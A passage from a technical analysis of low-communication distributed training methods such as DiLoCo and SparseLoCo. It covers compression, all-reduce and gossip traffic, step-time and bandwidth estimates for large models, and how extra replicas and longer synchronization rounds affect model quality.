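Error feedback alone does not explain the different results, however. Sarfi and colleagues added top-k to ordinary DiLoCo with and without error feedback, and both versions became much worse when the sites sent few values. SparseLoCo also removes the momentum from the outer optimizer. Sarfi and colleagues suspect that momentum keeps repeating the few large changes that the sites send, until these dominate later updates.

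They compared the methods on models with 512 million parameters, using eight replicas and 15 steps per round.

| Method | Share of values sent | Bits per value | Size of one update (megabytes) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-parallel | 100% | 16 | 1,020 | 2.69 |
| DiLoCo | 100% | 8 | 512 | 2.76 |
| SparseLoCo | 3.12% | 2 | 17.2 | 2.70 |
| SparseLoCo | 0.78% | 2 | 5.5 | 2.79 |

When Sarfi and colleagues removed the outer momentum from DiLoCo without adding anything else, the loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87. Momentum stores earlier changes, much like the leftovers in error feedback, so they tested whether one could replace the other. They gave each site its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every round, just as error feedback removes entries from the leftovers once they are sent. The loss was then 2.76, the same as with the outer momentum.

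Sending a random 3.12% of the values gave a loss of 2.98, compared with 2.70 for sending the largest 3.12%. Two bits per value worked as well as 32, but a single bit raised the loss to 4.79.

SparseLoCo also slightly outperformed DiLoCo on a 2B model with 16 replicas. On a small mixture-of-experts model, SparseLoCo reached a loss of 2.741, compared with 2.739 for data-parallel training and 2.803 for DiLoCo. Covenant-72B is by far the largest model trained with SparseLoCo, but no one trained the same model without compression for comparison. All these results come from the method's developers. The number of replicas may also explain part of the disagreement. Douillard and colleagues used two replicas in their main experiments and thought a related way of dropping values might do better with more.

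The choice of optimizer may matter too. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, an optimizer that treats each weight matrix as a whole. In *Sign compression for Muon*, Smirnova and Kravatskiy (2026) studied updates of one bit per parameter and proved that error feedback works when applied to the gradient but can fail when applied to Muon's output. An outer gradient is a sum of optimizer outputs, so a developer who trains with Muon cannot assume that error feedback will work.

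### Sparse updates save less when rounds are long

The more steps a round has, the more values the sites need to send. Sarfi and colleagues attribute this to each update drawing on more text, which spreads the changes over more weights. The table gives the lowest density they tested at which SparseLoCo still beat DiLoCo with the same number of steps per round. The bits per parameter are calculated here from 2 bits for each value sent, plus either 12 bits per value sent or 1 bit for every parameter to mark positions, whichever is smaller.

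| Steps per round (H) | Share of values sent | Bits per parameter | Saving compared with 4 bits for every parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.56% | 0.22 | 18 times |
| 50 | 6.25% | 0.88 | 4.6 times |
| 100 | 12.5% | 1.25 | 3.2 times |
| 250 | 25% | 1.5 | 2.7 times |

The savings from sparse updates and from longer rounds therefore do not simply multiply. Going from 15 to 100 steps per round reduces traffic per step by 85% if the sites send 4 bits for every parameter, but only by 14% with these sparse updates. The tests used models with 512 million parameters, so the exact densities may not hold for larger models. The test with 250 steps per round also used twice as much text as the others.

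### A ring of four sites

The factor 2(1 − 1/M) comes from a *ring all-reduce*. In a ring of four sites, for example, each site sends data only to the next. Each site splits its outer gradient into the same four quarters, A, B, C and D.

1. Site 1 sends its quarter A to site 2, while site 2 sends B to site 3, site 3 sends C to site 4 and site 4 sends D to site 1.
2. Each site adds its own version of the quarter it has received and passes the sum on. After three transfers, site 4 has the complete sum for A, site 1 for B, site 2 for C and site 3 for D.
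3. The complete quarters travel around the circle in the same way. After three more transfers, every site has all four.

With four sites, each site sends six quarters of the model, or 1.5 times its size. With M sites, each site makes 2(M − 1) transfers of 1/M of the model, for a total of 2(1 − 1/M) times the model's size. For Llama 3 405B at 16 bits per parameter, each of four sites sends 9.7 terabits, and the amount per site never exceeds 13 terabits, however many sites join.

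Quantization complicates this, because a ring passes on partial sums. Douillard and colleagues send 4-bit values but add them up in 32 bits for stability. Forwarding the sums at 32 bits would undo most of the saving, while rounding them again at every site would add new errors. The sites could avoid both problems by sending each 4-bit piece directly to the site that adds it up, which takes the same amount of data. That site would still have to send back the finished averages, and if it sent them at 16 bits, the mean over both directions would be 10 bits per parameter.

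### Central servers, all-gather and gossip

With a central server, each site uploads its outer gradient and downloads the result. Each site's link carries one model-sized payload in each direction, which is less than in a ring of three or more sites. The server's link carries M payloads in each direction, one for each site. For 64 sites and Llama 3 405B at 16 bits per parameter, that is 415 terabits each way per round.

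Splitting the server into parts removes this bottleneck. The central synchronizer in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* collects fragments of the model from the sites and returns updated ones. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, by Koneputugodage, says this synchronizer runs on all the participating machines' processors. If each of the M sites hosts an equal part, each site sends (1 − 1/M) of a payload to the other parts and the same amount of updated weights back to the other sites. Each site therefore sends 2(1 − 1/M) payloads in total, the same as in a ring.

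SparseLoCo normally uses an *all-gather*, in which every site receives the separate updates of all the others and averages them itself. Sparse updates are awkward to add up in transit because each site picks different positions, so the sum has more entries than any single update. With M sites, each one therefore receives M − 1 updates. In Covenant-72B, participants uploaded their updates to cloud storage, and the others downloaded them from there. With 20 participants, each one uploads about 2 gigabytes per round and downloads 37.

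In an all-gather, each site's download grows with the number of sites, so an all-gather of small updates eventually needs more bandwidth than a ring with larger ones. If the sparse updates use b_s bits per parameter and the ring uses b_d, the all-gather needs less download as long as the number of sites, M, is below 2b_d/b_s. Compared with a ring at 4 bits per parameter, sparse updates of 0.22 bits need less download with up to 36 sites. Rounds of 100 steps need 1.25 bits, which lowers the limit to six sites.

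*Gossip* keeps each site's traffic constant by having it average with only a few others in each round. With one partner per round, a site sends and receives one payload, however many sites there are. The sites' copies of the model never fully match, so the sites must exchange their weights as well as their changes. If a weight is 0.50 at one site and 0.54 at another, applying the same change to both leaves them 0.04 apart.

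Factored Gossip DiLoCo averages older weights while the sites train, and can also average the outer gradients afterward, while the sites wait. Koneputugodage reports the following results for a 1.5B model with eight replicas and 100 steps per round. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower is better. The amounts sent are calculated here for a ring of eight and given as multiples of the model's size.

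| Method | Sent during training | Sent while waiting | Utilization at 100 Mbit/s | Utilization at 200 Mbit/s | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiLoCo | 0 | 1.75 | 36% | 53% | 18.65 |
| Weights averaged among all sites | 1.75 | 0 | 56% | 100% | 19.42 |
| Weights among all sites, outer gradients in pairs | 1.75 | 1 | 36% | 66% | 18.80 |
| Both in pairs | 1 | 1 | 49% | 66% | 19.37 |

The amounts of data sent explain all eight utilization figures if sending one payload at 200 Mbit/s takes about half as long as the computing in a round. The third method moves more data than DiLoCo but keeps the chips busier at 200 Mbit/s, because the sites wait for less of that data. At 100 Mbit/s it loses this advantage, because averaging the weights takes longer than the computing meant to run at the same time.

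### Traffic per site and in total

The next table compares the methods for the same payload size. Each pair of numbers is one site's upload and download, in payloads.

| Method | 2 sites | 8 sites | 64 sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring all-reduce | 1 / 1 | 1.75 / 1.75 | 1.97 / 1.97 |
| Central server, each site | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Central server, the server itself | 2 / 2 | 8 / 8 | 64 / 64 |
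| All-gather, directly between sites | 1 / 1 | 7 / 7 | 63 / 63 |
| All-gather, through cloud storage | 1 / 1 | 1 / 7 | 1 / 63 |
| Gossip with one partner | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |

Each site's link has to be fast enough for that site's own traffic, but the network as a whole has to carry the total, which can grow quickly even when the traffic per site hardly changes. Going from 8 to 64 sites in a ring raises the traffic per site by only 13%, but the total rises ninefold, from 14 payloads to 126. In a direct all-gather, the total rises from 56 payloads to 4,032.

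## How long a site computes between synchronizations

The required link speed depends on how long a site computes in each round, which is Ht, the number of steps H multiplied by the time per step t. The developer chooses H, but t depends on how much arithmetic a step contains and how fast the site's chips perform it.

### Estimating the step time

The earlier estimate of six operations per parameter for every token counts both passes through the model. The forward pass multiplies each weight by a number and adds the product to a sum, which makes two operations, and the backward pass does about twice as much work. A site that processes B tokens per step therefore performs 6N_aB operations, where N_a is the number of active parameters. If its chips together achieve F useful operations per second, the step time is:

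t = 6N_aB / F

F is the number of chips, times each chip's peak speed, times the share of that peak the chips reach in practice. This share, called model FLOPs utilization, is typically 40%. It is separate from compute utilization, u.

JAX's *Training LLaMA 3 on TPUs* works through an example with 8,960 of Google's TPU v5p chips, each with a peak of 459 trillion operations per second. At 40% of that peak, the chips together perform 1.6 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and train Llama 3 70B in about 44 days. Each training step processes a batch of about 4 million tokens and takes 1.0 seconds.

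The factor of six is an approximation. For Llama 3.1 405B, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10¹⁶ operations per sequence of 8,192 tokens, 9% more than the rule gives. Most of the difference probably comes from attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, which the rule leaves out. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes an older formula with a factor of eight, which includes a second forward pass that some training software runs so that chips can discard intermediate results and save memory. Whichever factor a developer uses, the measurement of F has to count the same operations.

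### The number of parameters cancels out

Substituting this step time into V/Ht gives the base speed:

W = 2(1 − 1/M) × b × (N/N_a) × F / (6HB)

In a dense model, N and N_a are equal, so the number of parameters cancels out of the formula. Doubling the parameters doubles the data a site must send, but it also doubles the time the site takes to compute each step. The required bandwidth then depends on the site's throughput, F, divided by HB, the number of tokens it processes per round. In a mixture-of-experts model, the ratio N/N_a exceeds 1, which raises the required bandwidth.

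The table shows the effect for two Llama models of very different sizes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report, lists a configuration for the 405B model with 16,384 chips that achieve 400 teraflops (trillion operations per second) each. The table compares two sites of that size with two sites like the one in the TPU example, at 16 bits per parameter and 100 steps per round.

| | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 405B |
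|---|---|---|
| Chips per site | 8,960 | 16,384 |
| Site throughput (operations per second) | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 6.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Tokens per site per step (millions) | 4 | 16.8 |
| Step time (seconds) | 1.0 | 6.2 |
| Payload (terabits) | 1.1 | 6.5 |
| Base speed (Gbit/s) | 11 | 10 |

The larger model's payload and step time are both almost six times as large, so the two models need nearly the same link bandwidth. The larger site has four times the throughput, but this doesn't shorten the step because the site also processes about four times as many tokens per step.

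The formula also implies that faster chips need a faster link. If a developer replaces a site's chips with ones that are twice as fast and changes nothing else, each round takes half as long, so the link has to be twice as fast.

### Checking the 26-second step

The 6.2 seconds in the table is far below the 26 seconds that Charles and colleagues assumed for Llama 3 405B, but Meta's figures make the longer time unlikely. In the configuration with 16,384 chips, 128 groups of chips each process 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 16.8 million tokens in total. At six operations per parameter per token, a step for the model's 405 billion parameters requires 4.1 × 10¹⁹ operations, which take 6.2 seconds at Meta's measured throughput.

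Meta also lists a configuration with half as many chips and the same batch size. The next table gives the link speeds for both configurations when two sites each have the stated number of chips, process the full batch and stop computing during the transfer.

| Llama 3 405B, H = 100 | Step time (seconds) | Base speed (Gbit/s) | 80% utilization (Gbit/s) | 95% utilization (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
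| Step time assumed in the simulations | 26 | 2.5 | 10 | 47 |
| 8,192 chips at 430 teraflops | 11.6 | 5.6 | 22 | 106 |
| 16,384 chips at 400 teraflops | 6.2 | 10.4 | 42 | 198 |
| 16,384 chips, NVIDIA's operation count | 6.8 | 9.6 | 38 | 182 |

With 16,384 chips per site, the required speed is about four times the speed calculated from the 26-second step. The simulation results that use this step time need the same correction. For example, at 95% utilization and H = 100, the simulated 33.9 Gbit/s becomes about 142 Gbit/s.

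A step would take 26 seconds at a site with about 3,900 of these chips, or at one with 16,384 chips and a batch of 70 million tokens. Douillard and colleagues put the step at 26.9 seconds and describe this as an estimate for the first stage of Llama's training, but they do not show the calculation. The discrepancy is larger if chips reach 60% of their peak speed, as Charles and colleagues assumed, because Meta's 16,384 chips would then finish a step in 4.2 seconds.

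Steps would take less than 6.2 seconds early in the run because Meta used smaller batches then. It started with a batch of 4 million tokens, soon doubled it to 8 million, and went to 16 million only after 2.87 trillion of the 15.6 trillion training tokens. A site with all 16,384 chips would need about 3 seconds per step with the 8-million-token batch, so its link would have to be twice as fast for the first 18% of the training text as for the rest. The developer could avoid needing the faster link by using fewer chips or more steps per round during that period.

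The 20-second step that Charles and colleagues used for DeepSeek-V3 is more realistic. With 37 billion active parameters and Epoch AI's figure of 63 million tokens per batch, a step takes 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, so a site has to perform 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per second to finish in 20 seconds. On a cluster of 2,048 chips, the size described in DeepSeek's technical report, each chip would have to reach about 340 teraflops. That is plausible, since Meta's chips reached 400 to 430.

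The simulations therefore compared the two models at sites of different sizes, since the site implied for DeepSeek-V3 has less than half the throughput of the one implied for Llama 3. At a site with the throughput of Meta's 16,384 chips, a DeepSeek-V3 step would take 2.1 seconds and the base speed would be 50 Gbit/s, almost five times the speed for Llama 3 405B. This ratio is smaller than the 18-fold difference for equal batches because DeepSeek's batch is nearly four times as large.

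### Simulations with one-second and five-second steps

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* simulates its 5B model with steps of one and five seconds and with two and eight data centers. The table gives the link speed in Gbit/s needed for each level of utilization.

| Data centers and step time | Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 s | Data-parallel | 49 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 195 |
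| 2, 1 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 0.58 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| 2, 1 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| 2, 5 s | Data-parallel | 9.5 | 16 | 21 | 23 | 49 |
| 2, 5 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 2, 5 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 8, 1 s | Data-parallel | 85 | 140 | 183 | 198 | 391 |
| 8, 1 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
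| 8, 1 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| 8, 5 s | Data-parallel | 17 | 28 | 37 | 40 | 49 |
| 8, 5 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 8, 5 s | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.19 |

*Decoupled DiLoCo*, a Google DeepMind post (Douillard, 2026), highlights a drop in required bandwidth from 198 to 0.84 Gbit/s for eight data centers with one-second steps and 95% utilization. The ring formula confirms the number of data centers: each of eight sites sends 1.75 times as much as each of two, and 198 Gbit/s is 1.75 times the 113 Gbit/s needed for two.

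Making steps five times as long cuts the required speed to about a fifth, as the formula predicts. The data-parallel results also agree closely with the formula once it accounts for overlap with the backward pass. For two data centers and one-second steps, the formula gives 48, 80, 103 and 111 Gbit/s for the four lower levels of utilization. At 99% utilization it gives only 118 Gbit/s, while the simulated value is 195 Gbit/s.

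Decoupled DiLoCo reports lower bandwidths than the formula allows. With two data centers, one-second steps and 16 bits per parameter, the base speed is 3.3 Gbit/s, but the simulation reaches 99% utilization at 2.2 Gbit/s, which would carry only two thirds of the data. With eight data centers, the base speed is 5.8 Gbit/s, but the simulation reaches 95% utilization at 3.3 Gbit/s, which matches the two-site base speed only by coincidence. The paper does not explain the difference. At 4 bits per parameter, the formula gives 0.83 Gbit/s for two sites and 1.5 Gbit/s for eight, which are safer figures for planning. Data-parallel training at eight sites needs about 130 times as much bandwidth as this, whereas the published figures imply 236 times as much.

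A site that joins during the run, or returns after a long failure, needs more bandwidth because it has to copy the weights and the optimizer's two running averages from another site, which is three numbers per parameter. The other sites can keep training during this transfer as long as it finishes within one round. At 16 bits per number, finishing in that time requires an extra 10 Gbit/s with one-second steps or 2 Gbit/s with five-second steps, several times the traffic of ordinary synchronization.

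### Do larger models need faster links?

Douillard and colleagues write that the required bandwidth can fall as models grow if the sites keep training during the transfer, because larger models take longer to compute each step. Epoch AI instead calculates that a model n times as large needs n^1.7 times the bandwidth, or 50 times for a model ten times as large. The larger model has n times as much data to send, and its computing time per round shrinks in proportion to n^−0.7.

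Douillard and colleagues base their argument on the *square-cube law*. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes on the order of n³ operations, while each matrix has only n² entries, so computation grows faster than the amount of data. In a training step, however, one matrix holds the weights and the other holds a row of n numbers for each of the B tokens in the batch. The number of operations is proportional to Bn², and the outer gradient has n² entries. The ratio between them depends only on B, so computation grows faster than communication only if the batch grows along with the model.

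The law is more useful for pipeline parallelism, the setting in which Epoch AI describes it. Each site holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next site. Those results have n numbers per token, while the computation grows with n², so larger models need less communication relative to computation even with the same batch size.

Epoch AI's exponent comes from three assumptions about how developers scale up training:

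- The amount of training text grows in proportion to the model, so the total number of operations grows as n².
- The batch grows as n^0.3.
- The computing power also grows as n², so that the run takes no longer than before.

Computing time per step is proportional to model size times batch size divided by throughput, which is n × n^0.3 / n², or n^−0.7.

The claims are compatible because they assume different growth in computing power. The table shows the effect of making a dense model ten times as large. It uses Epoch AI's assumptions for text and batch size, and keeps the number of sites and the number of steps per round fixed.

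| Growth in each site's throughput | Step time | Required link speed | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 times | Half | 100 times |
| 2 times | 10 times | Unchanged | 50 times |
| 10 times | 2 times | 5 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | One fifth | 50 times | Unchanged |

The bandwidth requirement falls only if throughput grows more slowly than the batch size. A developer who trains a larger model on the same chips can therefore use a slower link, but training takes much longer.

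In the simulations by Douillard and colleagues, step times rise from 0.1 seconds for a 1B model to 4.9 seconds for a 100B model. They assumed "a reasonable amount of chips" but give no number. If the batch grew as n^0.3, these step times imply that computing throughput grew only about eightfold, compared with 10,000-fold under Epoch AI's assumptions. The 1B model would train on 25 billion tokens in 40 minutes, and the 100B model would train on 2 trillion in about four weeks. Even so, the base speed doubles over this range. The lower bandwidth requirement at high utilization probably comes from the larger number of fragments rather than the square-cube law.

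Epoch AI applies its exponent to INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters that Prime Intellect trained over the internet. The sites computed for about 38 minutes and then spent 7 minutes synchronizing. Epoch AI finds that if the sites had kept training during the transfer, the transfer would have filled the whole round once the model was 2.7 times as large. This limit is lower than the factor of five that the two times suggest, because a larger model would come with more chips and shorter rounds.

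### Adding sites

The effect of adding sites on the required link speed depends on what happens to the *global batch*, the number of tokens that all sites together process per step.

Charles and colleagues keep the global batch fixed as sites are added, so each of M sites processes 1/M of it. If the sites are equally powerful, the step time falls as 1/M, and the base speed grows in proportion to M − 1. If each site instead keeps the same batch size, the step time does not change. The base speed then rises only through the factor 2(1 − 1/M), so it at most doubles from its two-site value.

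The next table shows both cases for Llama 3 405B with 16,384 chips at every site, 16 bits per parameter and 100 steps per round.

| Sites | Step time with 16.8 million tokens in total (seconds) | Base speed (Gbit/s) | Step time with 16.8 million tokens per site (seconds) | Base speed (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 21 | 6.2 | 10 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 63 | 6.2 | 16 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 146 | 6.2 | 18 |
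| 16 | 0.39 | 313 | 6.2 | 20 |

The final column also applies when a developer splits one cluster among several sites and keeps the global batch the same. Each site then has proportionally fewer chips and tokens, so the step time stays at 6.2 seconds. Splitting a cluster therefore needs much less bandwidth than adding new sites to share the same batch.

Sites may run at different speeds. The Decoupled DiLoCo paper reports an experiment with eight sites and two generations of Google's chips, in which the slowest sites trailed the fastest by 18%. The researchers added another 10% of random variation. When every synchronization waited for all eight sites, the system spent 84% of its time on useful training, compared with 100% when it could proceed without the slower sites. Giving slower sites proportionally fewer tokens per step would equalize the step times, since t depends on B/F.

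### Why the batch cannot grow at will

Doubling the tokens per site per step halves the required link speed, but it also halves the number of steps, because a run has a limited amount of training text. Beyond a certain global batch size, the more accurate gradients no longer make up for the lost steps.

Charles and colleagues measured where the best batch size lies. They trained models of up to 2.4 billion parameters with batch sizes that increased in powers of two, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For each model size they fitted a curve to the final losses and took its lowest point as the best batch. They then fitted a power law to those points:

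- Data-parallel training: global batch = 0.226 × N^0.281
- DiLoCo with two replicas: global batch = 0.00769 × N^0.479

The paper defines batch size in tokens, but these formulas must use another unit. They give batch sizes of 98 and 239 for the 2.4B model, and 98 tokens would be a small fraction of one training sequence. The unit is probably sequences of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments. The next table converts the results on that assumption.

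| Model | Best global batch, data-parallel (millions of tokens) | Best global batch, DiLoCo with two replicas (millions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4B | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 10B | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 405B (extrapolated) | 0.85 | 5.7 |

DiLoCo works best with a larger batch than data-parallel training, which lowers its bandwidth requirement further. However, the sites have to share this batch. If two sites with 16,384 chips each divided a batch of 5.7 million tokens between them, a step for Llama 3 405B would take 1.1 seconds and the base speed would be 61 Gbit/s. That is six times the base speed when each site processes 16.8 million tokens per step.

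The extrapolation to 405B is a rough guide, because that model is about 170 times as large as the largest one used in the fit. Meta's actual batch was 20 times the value that the data-parallel law gives. The law predicts the batch with the lowest loss for a fixed amount of text, but a developer may use a larger batch and accept a slightly worse result to shorten the run. With DiLoCo, a larger batch seems to worsen the result less. Charles and colleagues found that doubling or quadrupling the batch greatly harmed data-parallel training but had little effect on DiLoCo with a single replica.

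Under a combined law for model size, N, and number of replicas, M, the best global batch is proportional to N^0.47 × M^0.34. Going from two sites to eight raises it by 60% and reduces each site's share by 60%. If the sites are equally powerful, the base speed rises by a factor of 4.4, compared with 7 if the global batch stays fixed and 1.75 if each site's batch stays fixed.

As models get larger, batch size grows much more slowly than the computing power needed to keep training time constant. If batch size grows with an exponent of 0.48, the value for two replicas, instead of Epoch AI's 0.3, a tenfold larger model needs a link 33 times faster rather than 50 times faster. A developer can offset the remaining increase by taking more steps per round (H). Raising H lowers the required link speed as much as raising the batch size (B) by the same factor. It doesn't change the total number of training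 steps, but it gives the replicas longer to drift apart.

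## What fewer synchronizations and more sites cost in model quality

The quality of the finished model limits how far a developer can raise H, because quality suffers as the replicas drift apart. Adding sites also lowers quality, even if H stays the same. By the formula alone, almost any link would do with a high enough H. Two sites that train Llama 3 405B with 16,384 chips each have a base speed of 10 Gbit/s at 100 steps per round, but at 10,000 steps per round it would be 0.1 Gbit/s, less than twice the upload speed of a typical home connection.

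Researchers usually measure this drop in model quality by evaluation loss, which is the loss on text the model has not seen in training. Even a 1% higher loss is roughly equivalent to cutting a training run's compute by a fifth.

### The gap to data-parallel training

Charles and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. For each size they compared data-parallel training with DiLoCo at 1, 2, 4 and 8 replicas and 30 steps per round. They tuned the learning rates and batch size for each combination. The total amount of text for a given model size was the same regardless of the number of replicas, so with eight replicas, each saw one eighth of it.

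They also trained models with 4 and 10 billion parameters, using up to four replicas. Tuning these models would have taken too much compute, so they predicted the settings from the smaller models. The table gives the difference in loss between DiLoCo and data-parallel training, calculated here from the published losses. Negative numbers mean DiLoCo had the lower loss.

| Model | Data-parallel loss | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
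|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.485 | −0.09% | +0.66% | +1.98% | +3.90% |
| 335M | 2.784 | −0.25% | +0.14% | +0.86% | +2.05% |
| 1.3B | 2.460 | −0.37% | +0.16% | +0.49% | +1.34% |
| 2.4B | 2.326 | −0.39% | −0.13% | +0.26% | +1.07% |
| 4B | 2.224 | −0.22% | −0.18% | +0.27% | not tested |
| 10B | 2.090 | −0.19% | −0.19% | +0.29% | not tested |

Up to 2.4 billion parameters, DiLoCo improves relative to data-parallel training as models grow, whatever the number of replicas. With four replicas, the improvement stops beyond that size. The curves Charles and colleagues fitted to each method imply that DiLoCo with four replicas should overtake data-parallel training at roughly 4 billion parameters, but at 10 billion it was still 0.29% behind.

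Imperfect settings could explain this. Charles and colleagues predicted the settings for DiLoCo in two ways, and for a single replica at 10B the resulting losses were 2.086 and 2.103. This 0.8% difference is larger than any gap between methods in the bottom row. Data-parallel training had only one set of predicted settings. The results for several replicas are more reliable, because with either set of DiLoCo settings, two replicas had a lower loss than data-parallel training and four replicas had a higher one.

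A single replica does better than data-parallel training because the outer optimizer's momentum helps even when there are no other replicas to average with. The table's comparison with data-parallel training therefore understates the harm from splitting the work, because it also includes the outer optimizer's benefit. Compared with one replica instead, eight replicas had a 1.5% higher loss at 2.4B parameters.

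The table also compares each method at its own best batch size. When Charles and colleagues increased the batch, data-parallel training fell behind DiLoCo with two and four replicas, and eventually with eight. Developers who use very large batches to finish sooner might therefore lose less quality, or none, by splitting the work. But when Thérien, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a 3.1B model in *MuLoCo*, ordinary DiLoCo got worse quickly as the batch grew.

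### Longer rounds

Charles and colleagues also tried rounds of H = 1, 5, 10, 30, 100 and 300 steps. One step per round gave the worst results. From five steps upward, the loss rose with H, but more slowly for larger models. They conclude that large models can synchronize quite infrequently. They retuned only the outer learning rate for each H, which slightly disadvantages values other than 30.

One step per round gives a poor result even though the replicas then communicate as often as in data-parallel training. The method differs from data-parallel training in that each replica runs AdamW on its own gradient before the averaging, and the outer optimizer adds momentum after every step. A developer whose link is fast enough to synchronize at every step should average the gradients instead.

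Douillard and colleagues varied H and M together for Streaming DiLoCo with overlap and 4-bit values. The table shows the evaluation loss.

| Model | Data-parallel | M = 2, H = 30 | M = 2, H = 100 | M = 4, H = 30 | M = 4, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 3.51 | 3.53 | 3.56 | 3.60 | 3.64 |
| 200M | 2.97 | 2.98 | 3.00 | 3.02 | 3.05 |
| 500M | 2.67 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 2.70 | 2.73 |
| 1B | 2.49 | 2.48 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 2.53 |
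| 4B | 2.25 | not tested | 2.26 | not tested | not tested |

For the 1B model, going from 30 to 100 steps per round raises the loss by 0.02 with two replicas and by 0.03 with four. Doubling the number of replicas raises it by about as much. Better tuning might reduce both increases. Douillard and colleagues kept the outer learning rate at 0.4 throughout, while Charles and colleagues found that the best value rises with both the number of steps per round and the number of replicas.

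Rounds of 500 steps or more look riskier. In Koneputugodage's 1.5B model with weights averaged among all eight sites, perplexity rose from 19.42 at 100 steps per round to 23.17 at 500, a 6% increase in loss. Ordinary DiLoCo did only slightly better at each round length.

At 1,000 steps per round, Koneputugodage found little harm to a 160M model but noticeable harm at 600M and 1.5B. Charles and colleagues report the opposite trend for rounds of up to 300 steps. Both findings can hold because they cover different round lengths. Koneputugodage's 160M and 600M models also trained on different datasets, so size may not explain the difference in harm.

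### Converting loss into compute

A developer can make up for a higher loss by training a larger model on more text. The extra compute needed for this expresses the cost of DiLoCo in a unit that developers pay for. Charles and colleagues fitted one formula to all their DiLoCo results up to 2.4B:

L = 19.226 × N^−0.0985 × M^0.0116

1. With M replicas the loss is M^0.0116 times the loss with one replica.
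2. To cancel this factor, the model has to be larger by a factor of M^(0.0116/0.0985), or M^0.118.
3. Compute grows as N² when the text grows with the model, so the extra compute is a factor of about M^0.24.

This comes to 1.18 times the compute for two replicas, 1.39 for four and 1.63 for eight. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 times for eight from the same paper's results. It also gives a naive estimate of six times for 10,000 nodes, which matches a power law through 1.5 at eight replicas. The formula above would give almost nine times. Neither number has much support, because 10,000 is 1,250 times the largest number of replicas in the data.

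The same reasoning converts any difference in loss. Raising the ratio of two losses to the power of 2/0.0985, or 20.3, gives the ratio of compute, so a 1% higher loss corresponds to about 22% more compute. Applied to the measured gaps to data-parallel training, the conversion gives:

| Model | M = 2 | M = 4 | M = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35M | 1.14 | 1.49 | 2.18 |
| 2.4B | 0.97 | 1.05 | 1.24 |
| 10B | 0.96 | 1.06 | not tested |

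The measured penalty for eight replicas falls from 2.18 times at 35M parameters to 1.24 times at 2.4B. The formula's exponent for M is constant, so it averages over this decline and gives 1.63 times at every size. Charles and colleagues tried three other forms and tested each on the 2.4B results, which they had left out of the fit. The best one lets the number of replicas change how fast the loss falls with model size. Its average error was 0.25%, compared with 0.44% for the simple formula.

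The formula implies that two replicas need 18% more compute, but in the measurements they beat data-parallel training at 2.4B, 4B and 10B parameters, and would need 3% to 4% less compute to reach the same loss. Part of this difference arises because the formula compares two replicas with one replica of DiLoCo rather than with data-parallel training. But at 10B, two replicas also matched one replica, at a loss of 2.086, so 18% is too high for two sites training a model of this size.

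The conversion also assumes that loss can fall to zero as models grow, but some of any text is unpredictable. Thérien and colleagues fitted a formula with a minimum loss of 1.711. For data-parallel training with AdamW, the part of the loss above that minimum falls as compute to the power of −0.195. Under this formula, closing a 1% gap takes 28% more compute at a loss of 2.14, the level of their 3.1B model, and 63% more at a loss of 1.9. If the percentage gap stopped shrinking, the percentage of extra compute needed to close it would rise as models got better. Thérien and colleagues think that 1.711 is probably too high, and a lower minimum would weaken this effect.

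Closing the gap with extra text alone takes more compute than using a larger model and more text. Douillard and colleagues trained a 1B model on up to 250 billion tokens, at which point data-parallel training reached a loss of 2.45 and four replicas reached 2.47. Data-parallel training had needed 2.5 times as much text to go from 2.52 to 2.45. At that rate, closing the gap of 0.02 takes about 30% more text, and so about 30% more compute, compared with 18% by the conversion above. The gap was 0.06 at 25 billion tokens, so longer training shrinks it.

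### More than eight sites

Thérien and colleagues compared AdamW and Muon as inner optimizers with up to 16 replicas, tuning models of up to 3.1 billion parameters at 30 steps per round. With more than two replicas, Muon lost less model quality relative to its own data-parallel baseline than AdamW did. With 16 replicas, each optimizer's gap to its baseline shrank as models grew, but with fewer replicas it did not shrink steadily.

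They then trained 15B models with settings extrapolated from the smaller models. With Muon, 16 replicas nearly matched one replica and equaled data-parallel AdamW on standard benchmarks. Data-parallel Muon is a stronger baseline than AdamW, reaching a loss of 2.128 at 3.1B compared with AdamW's 2.145, a difference equivalent to about 17% of compute.

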